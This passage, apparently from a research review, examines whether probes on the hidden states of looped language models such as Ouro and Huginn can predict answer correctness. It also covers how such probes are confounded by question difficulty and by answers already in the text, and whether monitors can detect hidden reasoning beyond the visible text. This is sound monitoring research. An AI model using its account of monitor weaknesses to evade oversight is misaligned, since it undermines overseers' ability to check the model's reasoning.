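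Language models may also reach answers without computing a clean sequence of intermediate values. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026), which tests for hidden intermediate values using pairs of nearly identical prompts, reports generic mixing of information. It relates this to earlier evidence that models can do arithmetic with a collection of rough heuristics. It also cites an unreviewed report that found no intermediate values in Ouro-1.4B-Thinking.

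Wang and Reid's experiments on Ouro are the closest comparison in a released model. Replacing a concept changed the answer as intended in 38% of their trials, compared with 79–97% for the small model with stored facts. Adding donor prompts that reach the same entity by another route would make such experiments more useful. If Ouro uses "Italy" as an intermediate step, copying the concept from a prompt about a boot-shaped country should have the same effect as copying it from one about the country whose capital is Rome.

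## Predicting from hidden states whether the answer will be correct

Someone reading a model's intermediate steps can spot a mistake only if they already know the correct steps, so a monitor usually needs another way to judge whether to trust an answer. A correctness probe predicts directly from the hidden states whether the answer will be correct.

The most detailed test on a looped model is Kirin's study of Ouro-RLTT, a single-author preprint whose fourth version dates from November 2026. The model's weights are not public, so other researchers can reanalyse the saved features and predictions but can't repeat the experiments from the start. Several early results shrank as Kirin added controls, so the study is useful for showing which simpler signals in a probe's results can be mistaken for a prediction of correctness.

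### From hidden states to a probability

To score a response, Kirin runs the model over the prompt and part of the response and records the hidden states after layers 24, 36 and 47 in each of the four loops. The 48 layers are numbered from 0, so layer 47 is the last. Kirin then averages the hidden states over the tokens, which gives one vector of 2,048 numbers for each of the twelve combinations of layer and loop. It concatenates these vectors to form the probe's 24,576 inputs.

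The next step, principal component analysis, reduces this number. It finds the directions along which the responses differ most and keeps only a few of them, 16 in one of the main tests. A logistic regression then turns a response's positions along these directions, z₁ to z₁₆, into a probability that the answer is correct:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁z₁ + … + w₁₆z₁₆)))

Training fits the weights w and the constant b, with a penalty on large weights. Cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on some questions and tests on the others, sets the strength of the penalty and the number of directions.

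All responses to a question go into the same set, either training or test. In an earlier paper on the same model, Kirin split the data at random, so closely related examples ended up in both sets and inflated the results. The confidence intervals are also computed by resampling whole questions, because the four responses to a question are not independent.

The main task, Horizon Logic, consists of synthetic puzzles in which the model is given a few facts and rules and must classify a statement as true, false or impossible to determine. For example, a puzzle might include the fact that it is raining and the rules that rain makes the road wet and that a wet road cancels the race. The statement "the race is cancelled" is then true, with a proof depth of 2 because the proof applies two rules. A program computes the correct answer to every puzzle. Kirin sampled four responses per question, each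 with up to 448 tokens, and asked the model to end with a line that begins "FINAL ANSWER".

### Answers already in the text

In earlier versions of the study, the probe used everything up to the final-answer line. On 680 logic questions, adding hidden states to simple text features (length, the model's token confidence and whether the response hit the token limit) raised AUROC from 0.652 to 0.763. On 170 GSM8K problems, it rose from 0.731 to 0.797.

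This was not a real forecast, because 56% of the usable responses to the 510 newer logic questions had already stated the correct conclusion by then, as Kirin later found. In others, the model wrote an empty "FINAL ANSWER:" line before it began to reason, so the cut removed the reasoning.

The GSM8K test had another flaw. To keep the right answer out of the text, Kirin cut each response just before the correct number first appeared, if that came before the final-answer line. Where the text ended therefore depended on whether the model had found the correct number, which is nearly the same as the label the probe had to predict.

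Many of the GSM8K labels were also wrong, because the original limit of 224 tokens cut off responses that would have reached the right answer. When Kirin repeated the procedure on 600 other problems, 60.6% of responses counted as correct, but with a limit of 448 tokens, 94.2% of usable responses were correct. The first probe had therefore partly learned to recognize responses that would exceed the token limit. Version 4 no longer describes these tests as "strictly pre-answer".

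### The first 48 tokens

To test whether correctness can be predicted before a response states its answer, Kirin generated responses to 599 new logic questions and read only the first 48 tokens of each. This was the longest cut at which at least 75% of the training responses had not yet stated an answer, according to a detector that searched for statements such as "the answer is C", "the statement is True" or a boxed option. Kirin fixed the detector and the 75% rule before generating any data. A later reading of 20 shortened responses found no stated answers.

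The test set had 412 such responses to 165 questions, 45 of them wrong in the end. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.758. Token confidence, meaning the average and the lowest log probability of the 48 tokens, reached 0.515, barely better than chance. Adding the hidden states to token confidence raised the AUROC by 0.243, with a 95% interval from 0.129 to 0.365.

The increase was similar at other cuts from 16 to 96 tokens. The detector missed answers under a bold heading, but removing the 15 affected responses raised the increase slightly, to 0.253. The test excludes the responses that never give a usable answer, about 23% of the total. A monitor could not identify those responses from the first 48 tokens, so the AUROC in practice could differ.

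### Question difficulty

Question difficulty alone can have a large effect on the AUROC. Suppose a model gives 100 responses to easy questions, 90 of them right, and 100 to hard questions, 60 of them right. A probe that sees only the difficulty gives every easy response a score of 0.9 and every hard one 0.6. There are 150 right and 50 wrong responses, which form 7,500 pairs:

| Right response | Wrong response | Pairs | Order of the scores |
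|---|---|---|---|
| easy | hard | 90 × 40 = 3,600 | right one higher |
| hard | easy | 60 × 10 = 600 | wrong one higher |
| easy | easy | 90 × 10 = 900 | tied |
| hard | hard | 60 × 40 = 2,400 | tied |

A tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 1,650) / 7,500 = 0.70. Yet this probe has no information about how any response is going, so a right and a wrong response to the same question always get the same score, and the AUROC within a single question is 0.50.

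Kirin's probe could easily work this way, because its input averages over the prompt tokens and the first 48 response tokens. On the 412 test responses, proof depth and prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.686. Adding the hidden states to these two features raised the AUROC by only 0.073, with an interval from −0.014 to 0.162.

Part of the drop came from fixing the method. The earlier combined probe had compressed the hidden states and the simple features together. The few simple features kept almost no weight alongside the 24,576 numbers in the hidden states, so they could hardly have helped even where they were informative. Kirin compressed only the hidden states from then on.

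These checks came after the result, so Kirin tested difficulty again on 1,164 new questions of proof depth 3 or 4, with the analysis fixed in advance. The new baseline combined token confidence with six facts about the question: its proof depth, the length of the prompt, the numbers of variables, facts and rules, and which option is correct. The baseline included the correct option, though it would be unknown for a new question, because the hidden states contain it and a probe could use it if the model does better on some options than on others. The new test labelled each response by its first final answer, since the model often keeps writing and answers again.

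| Questions and baseline | Baseline alone | Hidden states alone | Both | Increase (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set, token confidence | 0.515 | 0.758 | 0.758 | 0.243 (0.129 to 0.365) |
| Second set, token confidence | 0.530 | 0.683 | 0.683 | 0.153 (0.047 to 0.259) |
| Second set, with question features | 0.681 | 0.683 | 0.734 | 0.053 (−0.006 to 0.109) |
| Second set, with the state at the end of the prompt as well | 0.709 | 0.683 | 0.758 | 0.049 (0.008 to 0.089) |

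When the baseline uses only token confidence, the second set reproduces the first set's result. When the baseline also includes the question features, it predicts as well as the hidden states, and the increase of 0.053 cannot be distinguished from zero. Kirin's plan counts this result as unresolved. The result is also unusually sensitive to how the software breaks ties when it divides the questions for cross-validation, which it does arbitrarily. Across 31 random tie orders, the increase stayed between 0.052 and 0.064, but its interval excluded zero in 16 orders and included it in 15.

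The last row adds the hidden state at the final token of the prompt, which the model computes before it writes anything. Even with that included, the first 48 tokens improve the prediction by about 0.05. So the beginning of the response probably adds a little to what the question already reveals, though far less than the first test suggested. The table doesn't show how much of the probe's own score comes from difficulty, because the hidden states and the question features may partly overlap, and Kirin makes no claim about it.

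### Two responses to the same question

Comparing two responses to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. The test set for the second round of questions contained 73 pairs of one right and one wrong response, from 43 questions. Kirin's probe gave the right response the higher score in 74% of the pairs, with an interval from 64% to 83%. The baseline did so in 52%, because the question features are identical within a pair and only token confidence could separate the two responses.

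This is the strongest evidence that the probe picks up something about the individual response. The comparison was planned, and the result hardly changed with the tie order. Kirin later scored all 237 pairs from the second set, each with a probe that had not seen the question in training, and got 71%. The first set gave 68% over 209 pairs. The samples are still small. A question with two right and two wrong responses supplies four pairs, so 73 pairs amount to much less than 73 independent tests.

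Kirin found no sign in the hidden states of which wrong answer a response would give. It trained another probe on the first set to predict which option a response would choose. On 155 wrong responses, the probe picked the correct option 70% of the time and the option the model chose only 17% of the time. Most training responses were right, so the probe presumably learned to recognize the correct option, perhaps from the way the puzzles are built. When two responses to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each response to its own option 54% of the time, no better than chance.

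In the example of Anna's apples, an observer could then find some sign after the first few words that the response will go wrong, but could not tell that it will end in "6". Such a sign might be enough to decide which responses to check, but it would not show how the model reasons.

### What a reader of the text can see

Ouro's hidden states depend only on the prompt and the tokens so far, so in principle a sufficiently good reader of the same text could work out anything they reveal about the outcome, if necessary by running Ouro. To test whether the hidden states make this information easier to get in practice, Kirin trained three other classifiers on only the prompt and the same 48 tokens. Two are fine-tuned language models, DeBERTa-v3-large and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The third is a simple classifier that uses only which words and short strings of characters occur, giving more weight to the distinctive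 ones. The table gives their AUROC values on held-out questions.

| Classifier | First set, across questions | First set, 57 pairs within questions | Second set, across questions | Second set, 73 pairs within questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.758 | 0.719 | 0.683 | 0.740 |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.770 | 0.754 | 0.701 | 0.719 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.552 | 0.456 | 0.651 | 0.616 |
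| Word and character strings | 0.641 | – | – | 0.75 |

DeBERTa does about as well as the probe in every column. When comparing responses to the same question in the second set, even the classifier that only checks for words and strings does about as well. Over all 237 pairs, it ranked the right response higher 76% of the time, compared with 71% for the probe. Much of the information the probe picks up is therefore also in the wording of the first few lines.

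The agreement is less secure on the first set. When Kirin labelled each response by its first final answer instead of its last, DeBERTa's AUROC fell from 0.770 to 0.523, while the probe's was 0.777. Over all pairs in that set, the probe also beat DeBERTa by 0.096. Qwen performed poorly despite being larger than DeBERTa, so a text classifier's weak result doesn't prove that the text lacks the information. Kirin added the two language models after seeing the probe's results, but fixed every choice before training them.

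For safety monitoring, this comparison matters more than the AUROC, because the main worry about looped models is hidden reasoning. If a small language model can predict failures from 48 visible tokens about as well as a probe that reads all four loops, these experiments give no evidence that the loops contain information about failures beyond what is in the visible text. The probe may still be more convenient, since it is much smaller than a fine-tuned language model and can use states that Ouro already computes.

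### Wrong answers that come early

The wording may indicate how soon the model will answer. In 185 of the 237 pairs (78%), the final answer came earlier in the wrong response than in the right one. In those pairs, the probe ranked the right response higher 76% of the time. In the other 52 pairs, it did so 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

The final answer came after the 48 tokens in nearly every case, so the probe wasn't reading it. The probe was more likely detecting the style of a response that would reach its conclusion quickly. Kirin describes the pattern as consistent with a model that reaches a wrong answer too quickly.

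If that is right, the probe detects a habit that often leads to errors on this task, not the errors themselves. It would miss a slow, careful response that misapplies a rule. The timing analysis came after the main result, and 52 pairs are too few to rule out a moderate signal in the slower errors. A direct test, planned in advance, could use only pairs whose two responses state their answers at about the same point.

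### GSM8K and a second version of Ouro

Timing hardly separates right from wrong responses on GSM8K. Ranking the pairs by which answer comes later gives an AUROC of 0.53, compared with 0.78 on the logic questions. If the probe depends on timing, it should do poorly on GSM8K. It scored the right response higher in only 53% of 253 pairs from 93 problems.

Kirin's first attempt used 600 GSM8K problems, but Ouro-RLTT solves these so reliably that the test data contained only 21 wrong responses, below the planned minimum of 30. The second attempt used 2,000 problems from the training part of the dataset and a cut at 96 tokens. Across questions, the hidden states added 0.059 to a baseline of token confidence, prompt length and the number of steps in the reference solution. The interval runs from −0.039 to 0.156, which includes zero.

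Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, the model from which Ouro-RLTT was trained, received the same 1,164 logic questions. Its probe scored the right response higher in 57% of 102 pairs. Only 47% of the model's responses reached a final answer within the token limit, and the detector rule moved the cut to 32 tokens. Kirin read 20 of these 32-token beginnings. In most of them, the model was still adding invented options to the question's list instead of reasoning, so the probe had little reasoning to use.

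| Model and task | Pairs | Probe prefers the right response | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, first set | 209 | 68% | 60–76% |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, second set, test questions only | 73 | 74% | 64–83% |
| Ouro-RLTT, logic, second set, all questions | 237 | 71% | 65–77% |
| Ouro-RLTT, GSM8K | 253 | 53% | 45–61% |
| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, logic | 102 | 57% | 46–67% |

The last two intervals include both chance and a modest effect, so they neither confirm the signal nor rule it out. On the logic questions, Ouro-RLTT scored clearly higher than Ouro-2.6B-Thinking in a direct comparison. However, the pairs come from different questions, because the questions that drew both right and wrong responses differed between the two models. So far, the within-question result holds for one model on one kind of puzzle.

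### A correctness classifier for Huginn

*Latent Thinking Optimization* (Du, Dong and Ning, 2025) reports much higher values for predicting correctness from Huginn's states. The researchers sampled several responses to each question by starting Huginn's loops from different random noise, labelled each response by whether its answer was correct, and trained a classifier on the states from all 32 loops. The classifier is a transformer that reads the loops in order. Its stated dimensions imply around 600 million parameters, so it can learn far more complicated patterns than a linear probe.

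The classifier needs a single vector per loop, so the researchers tried averaging the states over the first ten tokens of the response, the last ten tokens, or the whole response. The table gives the AUROC on test questions from GSM8K, SVAMP (simpler word problems), CommonsenseQA (multiple-choice questions) and MBPP (short Python programs).

| Tokens in the average | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
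|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 | 0.742 | 0.980 | 0.595 | 0.742 |
| Last 10 | 0.863 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 0.773 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.671 | 0.807 |

The main results use all the tokens, so the classifier uses states from the finished response, including the answer. Du and colleagues also report that it works with only the first few loops. These states come from early in the looped computation, but they still cover every token of the completed text. The test has the same weakness as Kirin's final-answer line.

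The first row comes closer to a forecast, and its values are lower on every dataset, with the largest drop on GSM8K. On SVAMP, even the first ten tokens may well include the answer, because the responses are short. Huginn took 6 seconds on average to generate one, compared with 39.5 seconds on GSM8K. The researchers don't report how often the answer appeared that early.

Problem difficulty is an even more serious issue. When Du and colleagues sampled 20 responses to each of SVAMP's 1,000 test problems, Huginn got 454 problems wrong every time, 486 right every time, and only 60 sometimes right and sometimes wrong. With that mix, a score based only on how often Huginn solves each problem would reach an AUROC above 0.99. The classifier's 0.987 could therefore come almost entirely from distinguishing problems Huginn can solve from those it can't.

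The paper can't separate these explanations because it has no baseline for question difficulty and no classifier that reads only the text. For problems that drew both right and wrong responses, its plots do show the states of the two groups moving apart over the loops. But the states cover the tokens of the answer, so those of two responses with different answers would move apart even if nothing in them marked one response as wrong. Du and colleagues used the classifier to choose among responses to the same problem, and the resulting gains are better evidence of a real, if small, signal.

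The same doubt applies to their finding that correct and incorrect responses differ in the geometry of their states. For example, the states of correct responses had a lower effective rank, meaning that fewer directions account for most of the variation between tokens. But the comparison pools all the questions in a dataset without controlling for length or difficulty, and longer responses have more room for variation because they contain more tokens.

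Du and colleagues used Huginn's coda to decode its hidden states on one-digit arithmetic problems at four points in the computation, numbered 16, 32, 48 and 64. For "(3 * 2) + 1", the top tokens were "-", "6", "6" and "7". Lu and colleagues had looked for this sequence in Huginn, the intermediate result followed by the final result. For "(8 - 2) + 2", the top token stayed at "6" to the end, as if the model had stopped after the subtraction, and the correct "8" never rose above third place.

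An observer who saw the second sequence would learn that the answer was wrong and which step was missing, and no correctness probe provides both. But these are two of six chosen examples, with no count of how often such sequences occur and no interventions. In another of the six, "(3 - 2) + 6", the top token went from "1" to "3" to "4", which doesn't match any sensible sequence of steps.

### Comparable probes in ordinary transformers

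Correctness can also be predicted from the hidden states of models without loops. Du and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on the layers of ordinary models and got an AUROC of 0.868 on GSM8K with Mistral-7B, close to Huginn's 0.884. Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, used the state at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B would solve mathematics problems. On data with equal numbers of right and wrong responses, the predictions were right 60–76% of the time, compared with 54–69% for BERT, a text classifier. For programming tasks, *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 from the same position, against 0.657 for prompt length. In an ordinary model, however, the state at the end of the prompt is identical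 for every response to that prompt. A probe on that state therefore gives every response to a question the same score, so its success has to come from differences between questions.

David (2025), in *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, read the states slightly later and reached an AUROC of 0.84 after four tokens of reasoning. The test combined 750 easy mathematics problems, of which Qwen3-8B solved 85%, with 750 hard ones, of which it solved 32%. At those rates, knowing only whether a problem is easy or hard gives an AUROC of 0.77. The probe reached 0.77 on the easy problems alone and 0.72 on the hard ones, so it detects more than whether a problem is easy or hard. Each problem had only one response, so right and wrong answers to the same question could not be compared. According to Kirin's summary, however, Sun and colleagues (2026) found that the states of right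 and wrong solutions look alike in the early steps of the reasoning and separate only in the later ones, though still before the answer.

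## At which loop the information becomes readable

Kirin's correctness probe reads all four loops together, so its results don't show when the signal appears. In another experiment on Ouro-RLTT, Kirin trained separate probes on single layers of single loops. The early-layer probes worked poorly on the first loop and much better on the second and third. But these probes rank finished answers by quality, whereas the correctness probe predicts whether the model's own reasoning will succeed.

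### Ranking finished answers

The data consist of groups of candidate answers to the same question, drawn from public datasets on alignment, reasoning, mathematics, coding and logic. Ouro-RLTT reads each candidate, and Kirin averages the hidden states over the tokens. For two candidates A and B with average states h(A) and h(B), the probe calculates

s(A, B) = w · (h(A) − h(B))

where w holds the learned weights. A positive score ranks A above B. Swapping the candidates only reverses the sign, so the probe can't favour a candidate for coming first. Kirin chose this form because a scorer in an earlier paper had learned to do exactly that.

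The measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of groups in which the probe's top-ranked candidate is among the best candidates. Guessing would score 0.28. The test set has 600 groups, 120 from each area.

The candidates contain their answers, and many of the wrong ones in coding and mathematics are correct answers with an error deliberately added. A probe could learn to recognize such errors without learning how Ouro's own reasoning fails. When Kirin applied ranking probes to answers Ouro had written itself, the AUROC was 0.35–0.48, at or below chance. That test covered 16 questions, but it is a reason not to assume that the correctness signal becomes readable at the same loops.

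### The rise over the first three loops

The table shows top-1 accuracy at the earliest layer that Kirin probed in each of four Ouro models. The last column gives two late layers for comparison.

| Model | Layer | Loop 1 | Loop 2 | Loop 3 | Loop 4 | Late layers, loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-RLTT | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.64 and 0.61 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 8 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.63 and 0.58 |
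| Ouro-2.6B-Thinking | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 and 0.60 |
| Ouro-1.4B | 4 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.56 and 0.55 |

In the three larger models, the second loop brings most of the gain, and by the third loop layer 8 is about as readable as the late layers. In Ouro-1.4B, the third loop adds slightly more than the second at layer 8, and the early layers end up more readable than the late ones.

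The first-loop figures are weaker than they look because probes that Kirin also trained on shuffled labels, which should score at chance, reached 0.33–0.42. Kirin has not found out why. Length is not an obvious explanation, since choosing the longest or the shortest candidate scores below chance. At layer 8 of Ouro-RLTT, the real probe beats its shuffled control by only 0.06 on the first loop, compared with 0.19 on the fourth. Each control is a single fit, so it gives only a rough estimate of how well a probe trained on shuffled labels can score.

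It is also uncertain whether the gain comes in the second loop. In the first loop, Kirin probed layers 8, 16 and 24, where accuracy stays between 0.40 and 0.43. The next measurement is 32 layers later, at layer 8 of the second loop, so the information could have become readable in the second half of the first loop. Probes on layers 36 and 47 of that loop would settle this, but Kirin trained probes on those layers only for loop 4.

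### Moving a probe from one loop to another

Because Ouro repeats the same layers, a probe trained at layer 8 on one loop can be applied unchanged to layer 8 on another. If it works there, the two loops probably store the information in a similar form.

When tested on the fourth loop, probes trained on the first loop had accuracy 0.11–0.21 lower than probes trained on the fourth loop. Probes trained on the second and third loops showed no measurable loss. In version 3 of the study, Kirin concluded that the first loop stores information about quality in a different form from the later loops.

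Version 4 also moves the probes backwards, and the conclusion changes. The table converts the reported differences into accuracies.

| Layer | Loop-1 probe on loop 1 | Loop-4 probe on loop 1 | Loop-1 probe on loop 4 | Loop-4 probe on loop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| 24 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

At layers 16 and 24, a probe trained on the fourth loop works about as well on the first loop as one trained on the first loop. Kirin's explanation is that all loops use largely the same direction in the state to represent quality, but the first loop holds the information only weakly.

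Suppose good and bad candidates differ by 1 unit along this direction on the first loop and by 5 units on the fourth, with equal random variation on both. A probe trained on the first loop gets partly wrong weights, because the right direction is hard to distinguish from thousands of irrelevant ones. It therefore misses much of the larger difference when applied to the fourth loop. A probe trained on the fourth loop finds the direction more accurately and can pick up whatever signal the first loop contains. If the two loops used unrelated directions, a probe trained on either loop should fail on the other.

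In the table, the first-loop probes at layers 16 and 24 score higher on the fourth loop (0.49 and 0.50) than on the loop they were trained on (0.43 and 0.42). This is another sign of a shared direction, since we would expect it if the information had become stronger along roughly the same direction.

The evidence at layer 8 is poor. The fourth-loop probe scores 0.36 on the first loop, barely above the shuffled control's 0.35, and Kirin acknowledges that this layer may store part of the information differently. There are no shuffled controls for the first loop at layers 16 and 24. Kirin assumes that an unrelated probe would score at the chance rate of 0.28 there, but the controls elsewhere suggest it could score higher.

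Other causes could produce the same asymmetry. The scale of the states or the correlations between their numbers may change from loop to loop, and each loop may add its own components. Training lasted only 60 steps, which may suit some loops better than others. Kirin added the backward moves after seeing the first results and ran them only on Ouro-RLTT, with one probe for each layer and loop.

A shared direction is compatible with Wang and Reid's finding that an averaged matrix can't carry "Italy" from one Ouro loop to the next. Even if Ouro translates its state at every loop boundary, it uses the same layers to do so each time, so layer 16 could use the same format on every loop. This would also fit Blayney and colleagues' finding that a looped block tends to repeat its stages of processing on each loop.

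### Huginn and an ordinary transformer

Ranking probes trained on Ouro-RLTT also work on the base and Thinking versions of Ouro-2.6B, where their accuracy is within 0.028 of that of probes trained on those models. The additional reinforcement learning therefore did not create the signal.

In Huginn, top-1 accuracy rose from 0.33 on the first loop to 0.44 on the eighth, an increase of 0.107 (95% interval 0.058 to 0.157). The rise came after the third loop, where accuracy was still only 0.30. On loops 2 to 4, which held hardly any more readable information than the first, a probe trained on the first loop did not do measurably worse than probes trained on those loops. By the eighth loop, its accuracy was 0.093 lower than that of a probe trained there.

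The loop numbers of the two models aren't comparable. Eight loops of Huginn, with its prelude, amount to 34 layers, less than one pass through Ouro-2.6B's 48. Huginn's 0.44 is therefore better compared with Ouro-RLTT's 0.42 at layer 24 of the first loop than with the figures from Ouro's later loops. Eight loops are a quarter of Huginn's training average, so its accuracy could rise further with more loops.

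A model can carry such a signal without loops. Kirin trained similar probes on MiniCPM-2B-sft, an ordinary transformer with 40 layers, and tested them on a larger set of 3,525 groups. The probes reached 0.544, compared with 0.627 for Ouro-RLTT on the same groups. The gap can't be attributed to looping because the models also differ in training data, training objective and width. Looping does let researchers compare the same layer at several points in the computation.

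### The developers' probes and what they say about faithfulness

Ouro's developers trained their own probes, as they report in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. Ouro-1.4B had to decide whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, which is often ambiguous. The probes predicted which answer the model would give after a particular loop, whether or not that answer was correct.

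The probes' AUROC rose quickly within each loop and fell part of the way back when the next loop began. Probes on the state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the next loop's answer. The partial fall fits the idea that each loop has to rebuild some of its content. Kirin's ranking probes showed no such fall between layer 24 on the second loop and layer 8 on the third, so the fall may depend on what a probe is trained to predict.

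The developers also compared the two-choice answers from different loops on 1,000 pairs of questions. Loops 2 and 3 agreed on 551 pairs, but loops 2 and 4 agreed on only 361, so at least 190 answers changed between loops 3 and 4. From the fourth loop onwards, neighbouring loops agreed almost completely. The early loops agreed much less than Ouro's do on ordinary text, where most top tokens are final after one loop.

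The developers take these changes as evidence that Ouro's hidden reasoning is faithful, meaning that it follows a correct procedure and causes the answer. They contrast Ouro with Qwen3-4B-Thinking, which writes out its reasoning. On the same task, a probe could predict Qwen's eventual answer with an AUROC of 0.99, so the written reasoning seemed to change almost nothing. In Ouro, later loops often changed the earlier answer.

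Disagreement between loops is weak evidence that the process is faithful. By the developers' definition, changing an intermediate state in a faithful process should change the answer, but they measured disagreement instead of intervening on the states. A model that switched answers at random would also disagree with itself, and the agreement counts don't show whether the later answers were better.

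The 36% agreement is itself suspicious, because two unrelated sets of yes/no answers, each split evenly, would agree on about half the pairs. Suppose loop 2 answers "yes" to 80% of the pairs and loop 4 to 20%, with no other connection between them. They would then agree on

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 32%

of the pairs. A general shift from "yes" to "no" could therefore explain much of the disagreement without any closer look at the individual questions. Wang and Reid's concept replacements in Ouro come closer to the test that the developers' definition requires.

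### The first loop's cache

A test of memory use gives the clearest sign that Ouro's first loop differs from the others. When a transformer generates text, each attention layer keeps a cache of two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token so that later tokens can use them. Ouro keeps a separate cache for each loop, which takes four times the memory of a single cache. The developers tested whether Ouro-1.4B stays accurate when it generates text with only one cache. The table gives its accuracy in percent.

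| Cache kept while writing | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| All four loops | 78.92 | 82.40 |
| Last loop only | 78.85 | 80.40 |
| Average of the four | 78.73 | 78.52 |
| First loop only | 18.73 | 8.43 |

Like Kirin's probes, the caches are asymmetric. The last loop's cache can replace the first loop's, but the first loop's cache can't replace the later ones. Either the first loop lacks information that the later loops need, or it stores it in a form they can't use. The developers did not test the second or third loop's cache alone, so the result doesn't show how much of the difference the second loop removes.

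The favourable results for a single cache are disputed. In the developers' test, the model kept all four caches for the prompt, and they report a loss of more than ten points on GSM8K when they also shared the prompt's cache. *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) reports that GSM8K accuracy fell from 78.09% to 0.23% when every loop of Ouro-1.4B overwrote the same cache. The paper suggests that the results may differ because of how the prompt was handled, but notes that the developers' loss was much smaller even with a shared prompt cache.

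Accuracy recovered to 72.40% when the first loop had its own cache and the other three shared a second one, so the later loops can mostly use each other's stored vectors as long as the first loop's are kept separate. The same arrangement in the looped model from *Closing the Loop* lowered accuracy by 3.7 points on 300 GSM8K problems, a drop the paper describes as within sampling noise.

Huginn works without a separate cache for each loop. With 16 loops, it solved 30.93% of GSM8K problems with separate caches and 32.52% with one shared cache. With only nine loops, sharing raised accuracy from 12.43% to 25.25%. Sharing probably helps because the early loops for a new token can use the finished states of the tokens before it.

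### Accuracy after each loop

Ouro's own answers also improve most with the second loop. Its developers report that Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scores 19.0% with one loop, 68.6% with two and 76.4% with four on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. When *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* tested Ouro on 200 GSM8K problems without letting it write out its reasoning, accuracy was 6.5% after one loop, 20.0% after two, 22.5% after three and 23.0% after four.

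Part of this jump may be unrelated to reasoning. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* points out that the second loop brings a similar gain on every benchmark in the developers' results for the base model, including HellaSwag, and that the model may simply be poor at producing output after one loop.

*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) shows that poor output can't be the whole explanation. Its questions describe who has which box and what colour each box contains. After one loop, Ouro-2.6B correctly answered more than 99% of the questions about a single link, but only 65% of those that required two links to find a person's colour. A second loop raised this to 97%. The first loop's output was good enough for simple retrieval, so the second loop must have helped combine the facts.

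A public dataset, *Depth-recurrent LM probe artifacts*, contains hidden states from Ouro-1.4B runs with up to 20 loops. Its documentation gives accuracy but no probe results. On GSM8K, accuracy rises from 20% with one loop to 63% with two and peaks at 79% with four. It then falls to 11% with 16 loops and below 2% with 20, where the model repeats itself without finishing. Probes trained on these states could test whether information about correctness remains readable after the model stops producing usable answers.

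## What happens when the readouts are put to use

A readout that carries information about an answer should improve a decision, such as when to stop the loops or which response to trust, beyond what signals that are easier to obtain already allow. Hidden states may add nothing to a monitor that already uses response length, the model's confidence in its tokens and agreement with other responses. Most decisions also need a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure whether a threshold that works on one set of questions will work on another.

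### Stopping the loops early

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* compares trained exit gates with simple rules based on the model's own predictions. A gate gives a probability e(t) of stopping after loop t, provided that the model has got that far. The probability of stopping at exactly loop t is then

q(t) = e(t) · (1 − e(1)) · … · (1 − e(t−1))

and the last loop takes whatever probability remains. In use, the model stops once these probabilities add up to a chosen threshold. If e(1) = 0.2 and e(2) = 0.5, then q(1) = 0.2 and q(2) = 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 stops the model after loop 2.

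The simple stopping rules need no training. A confidence rule stops looping once the top probability, or the gap between the two highest scores, is large enough. A convergence rule stops once the predictions or the hidden state barely change from one loop to the next. Both use only the loops already run, unlike Luo and Yu's tests, which need the final loop's scores.

Popescu and colleagues trained small models with four layers and six loops on arithmetic modulo 23, using expressions of up to ten operations. They trained some models jointly with a gate and others without one. In the models without a gate, each loop's prediction counted for a fixed share of the training loss. The shares were either equal or favoured the early loops (0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17). The table gives the number of loops needed to reach 95% and 98% accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

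| Training | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% | Loops for 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | gap between top two scores | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Gate, pulled towards equal shares | linear gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Gate, pulled towards equal shares | larger gate | 4.30 | not reached |
| Early loops favoured | gap between top two scores | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Gate, pulled towards early loops | linear gate | 2.80 | not reached |
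| Gate, pulled towards early loops | larger gate | 3.58 | not reached |

In the models without a gate, the simple rule saved about half the loops. Running the same number of loops on every question took 4.50 loops to reach 95% with equal shares and 2.50 with the early loops favoured.

The second task was parity, or determining whether a string of up to 40 bits contains an odd number of ones. Every method got at least 98.7% right, but confidence rules used fewer loops, averaging 1.24 to 1.30 compared with 1.42 to 2.37 for gates.

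### Why the gates did worse

The gates did worse mainly because of what they did during training. The loss for a model with a gate is

L = Σ q(t) · ℓ(t) + β · KL(q ‖ π)

where ℓ(t) is the prediction loss after loop t, π is the preferred spread of exits and β sets how strongly training enforces it. The same q that decides when to stop also decides how much each loop learns. If the gate gives loop 1 a probability of 0.70 and loop 5 only 0.02, an error at loop 1 counts 35 times as much as the same error at loop 5. A gate that moves away from a loop before that loop has become useful may therefore keep it from ever becoming useful.

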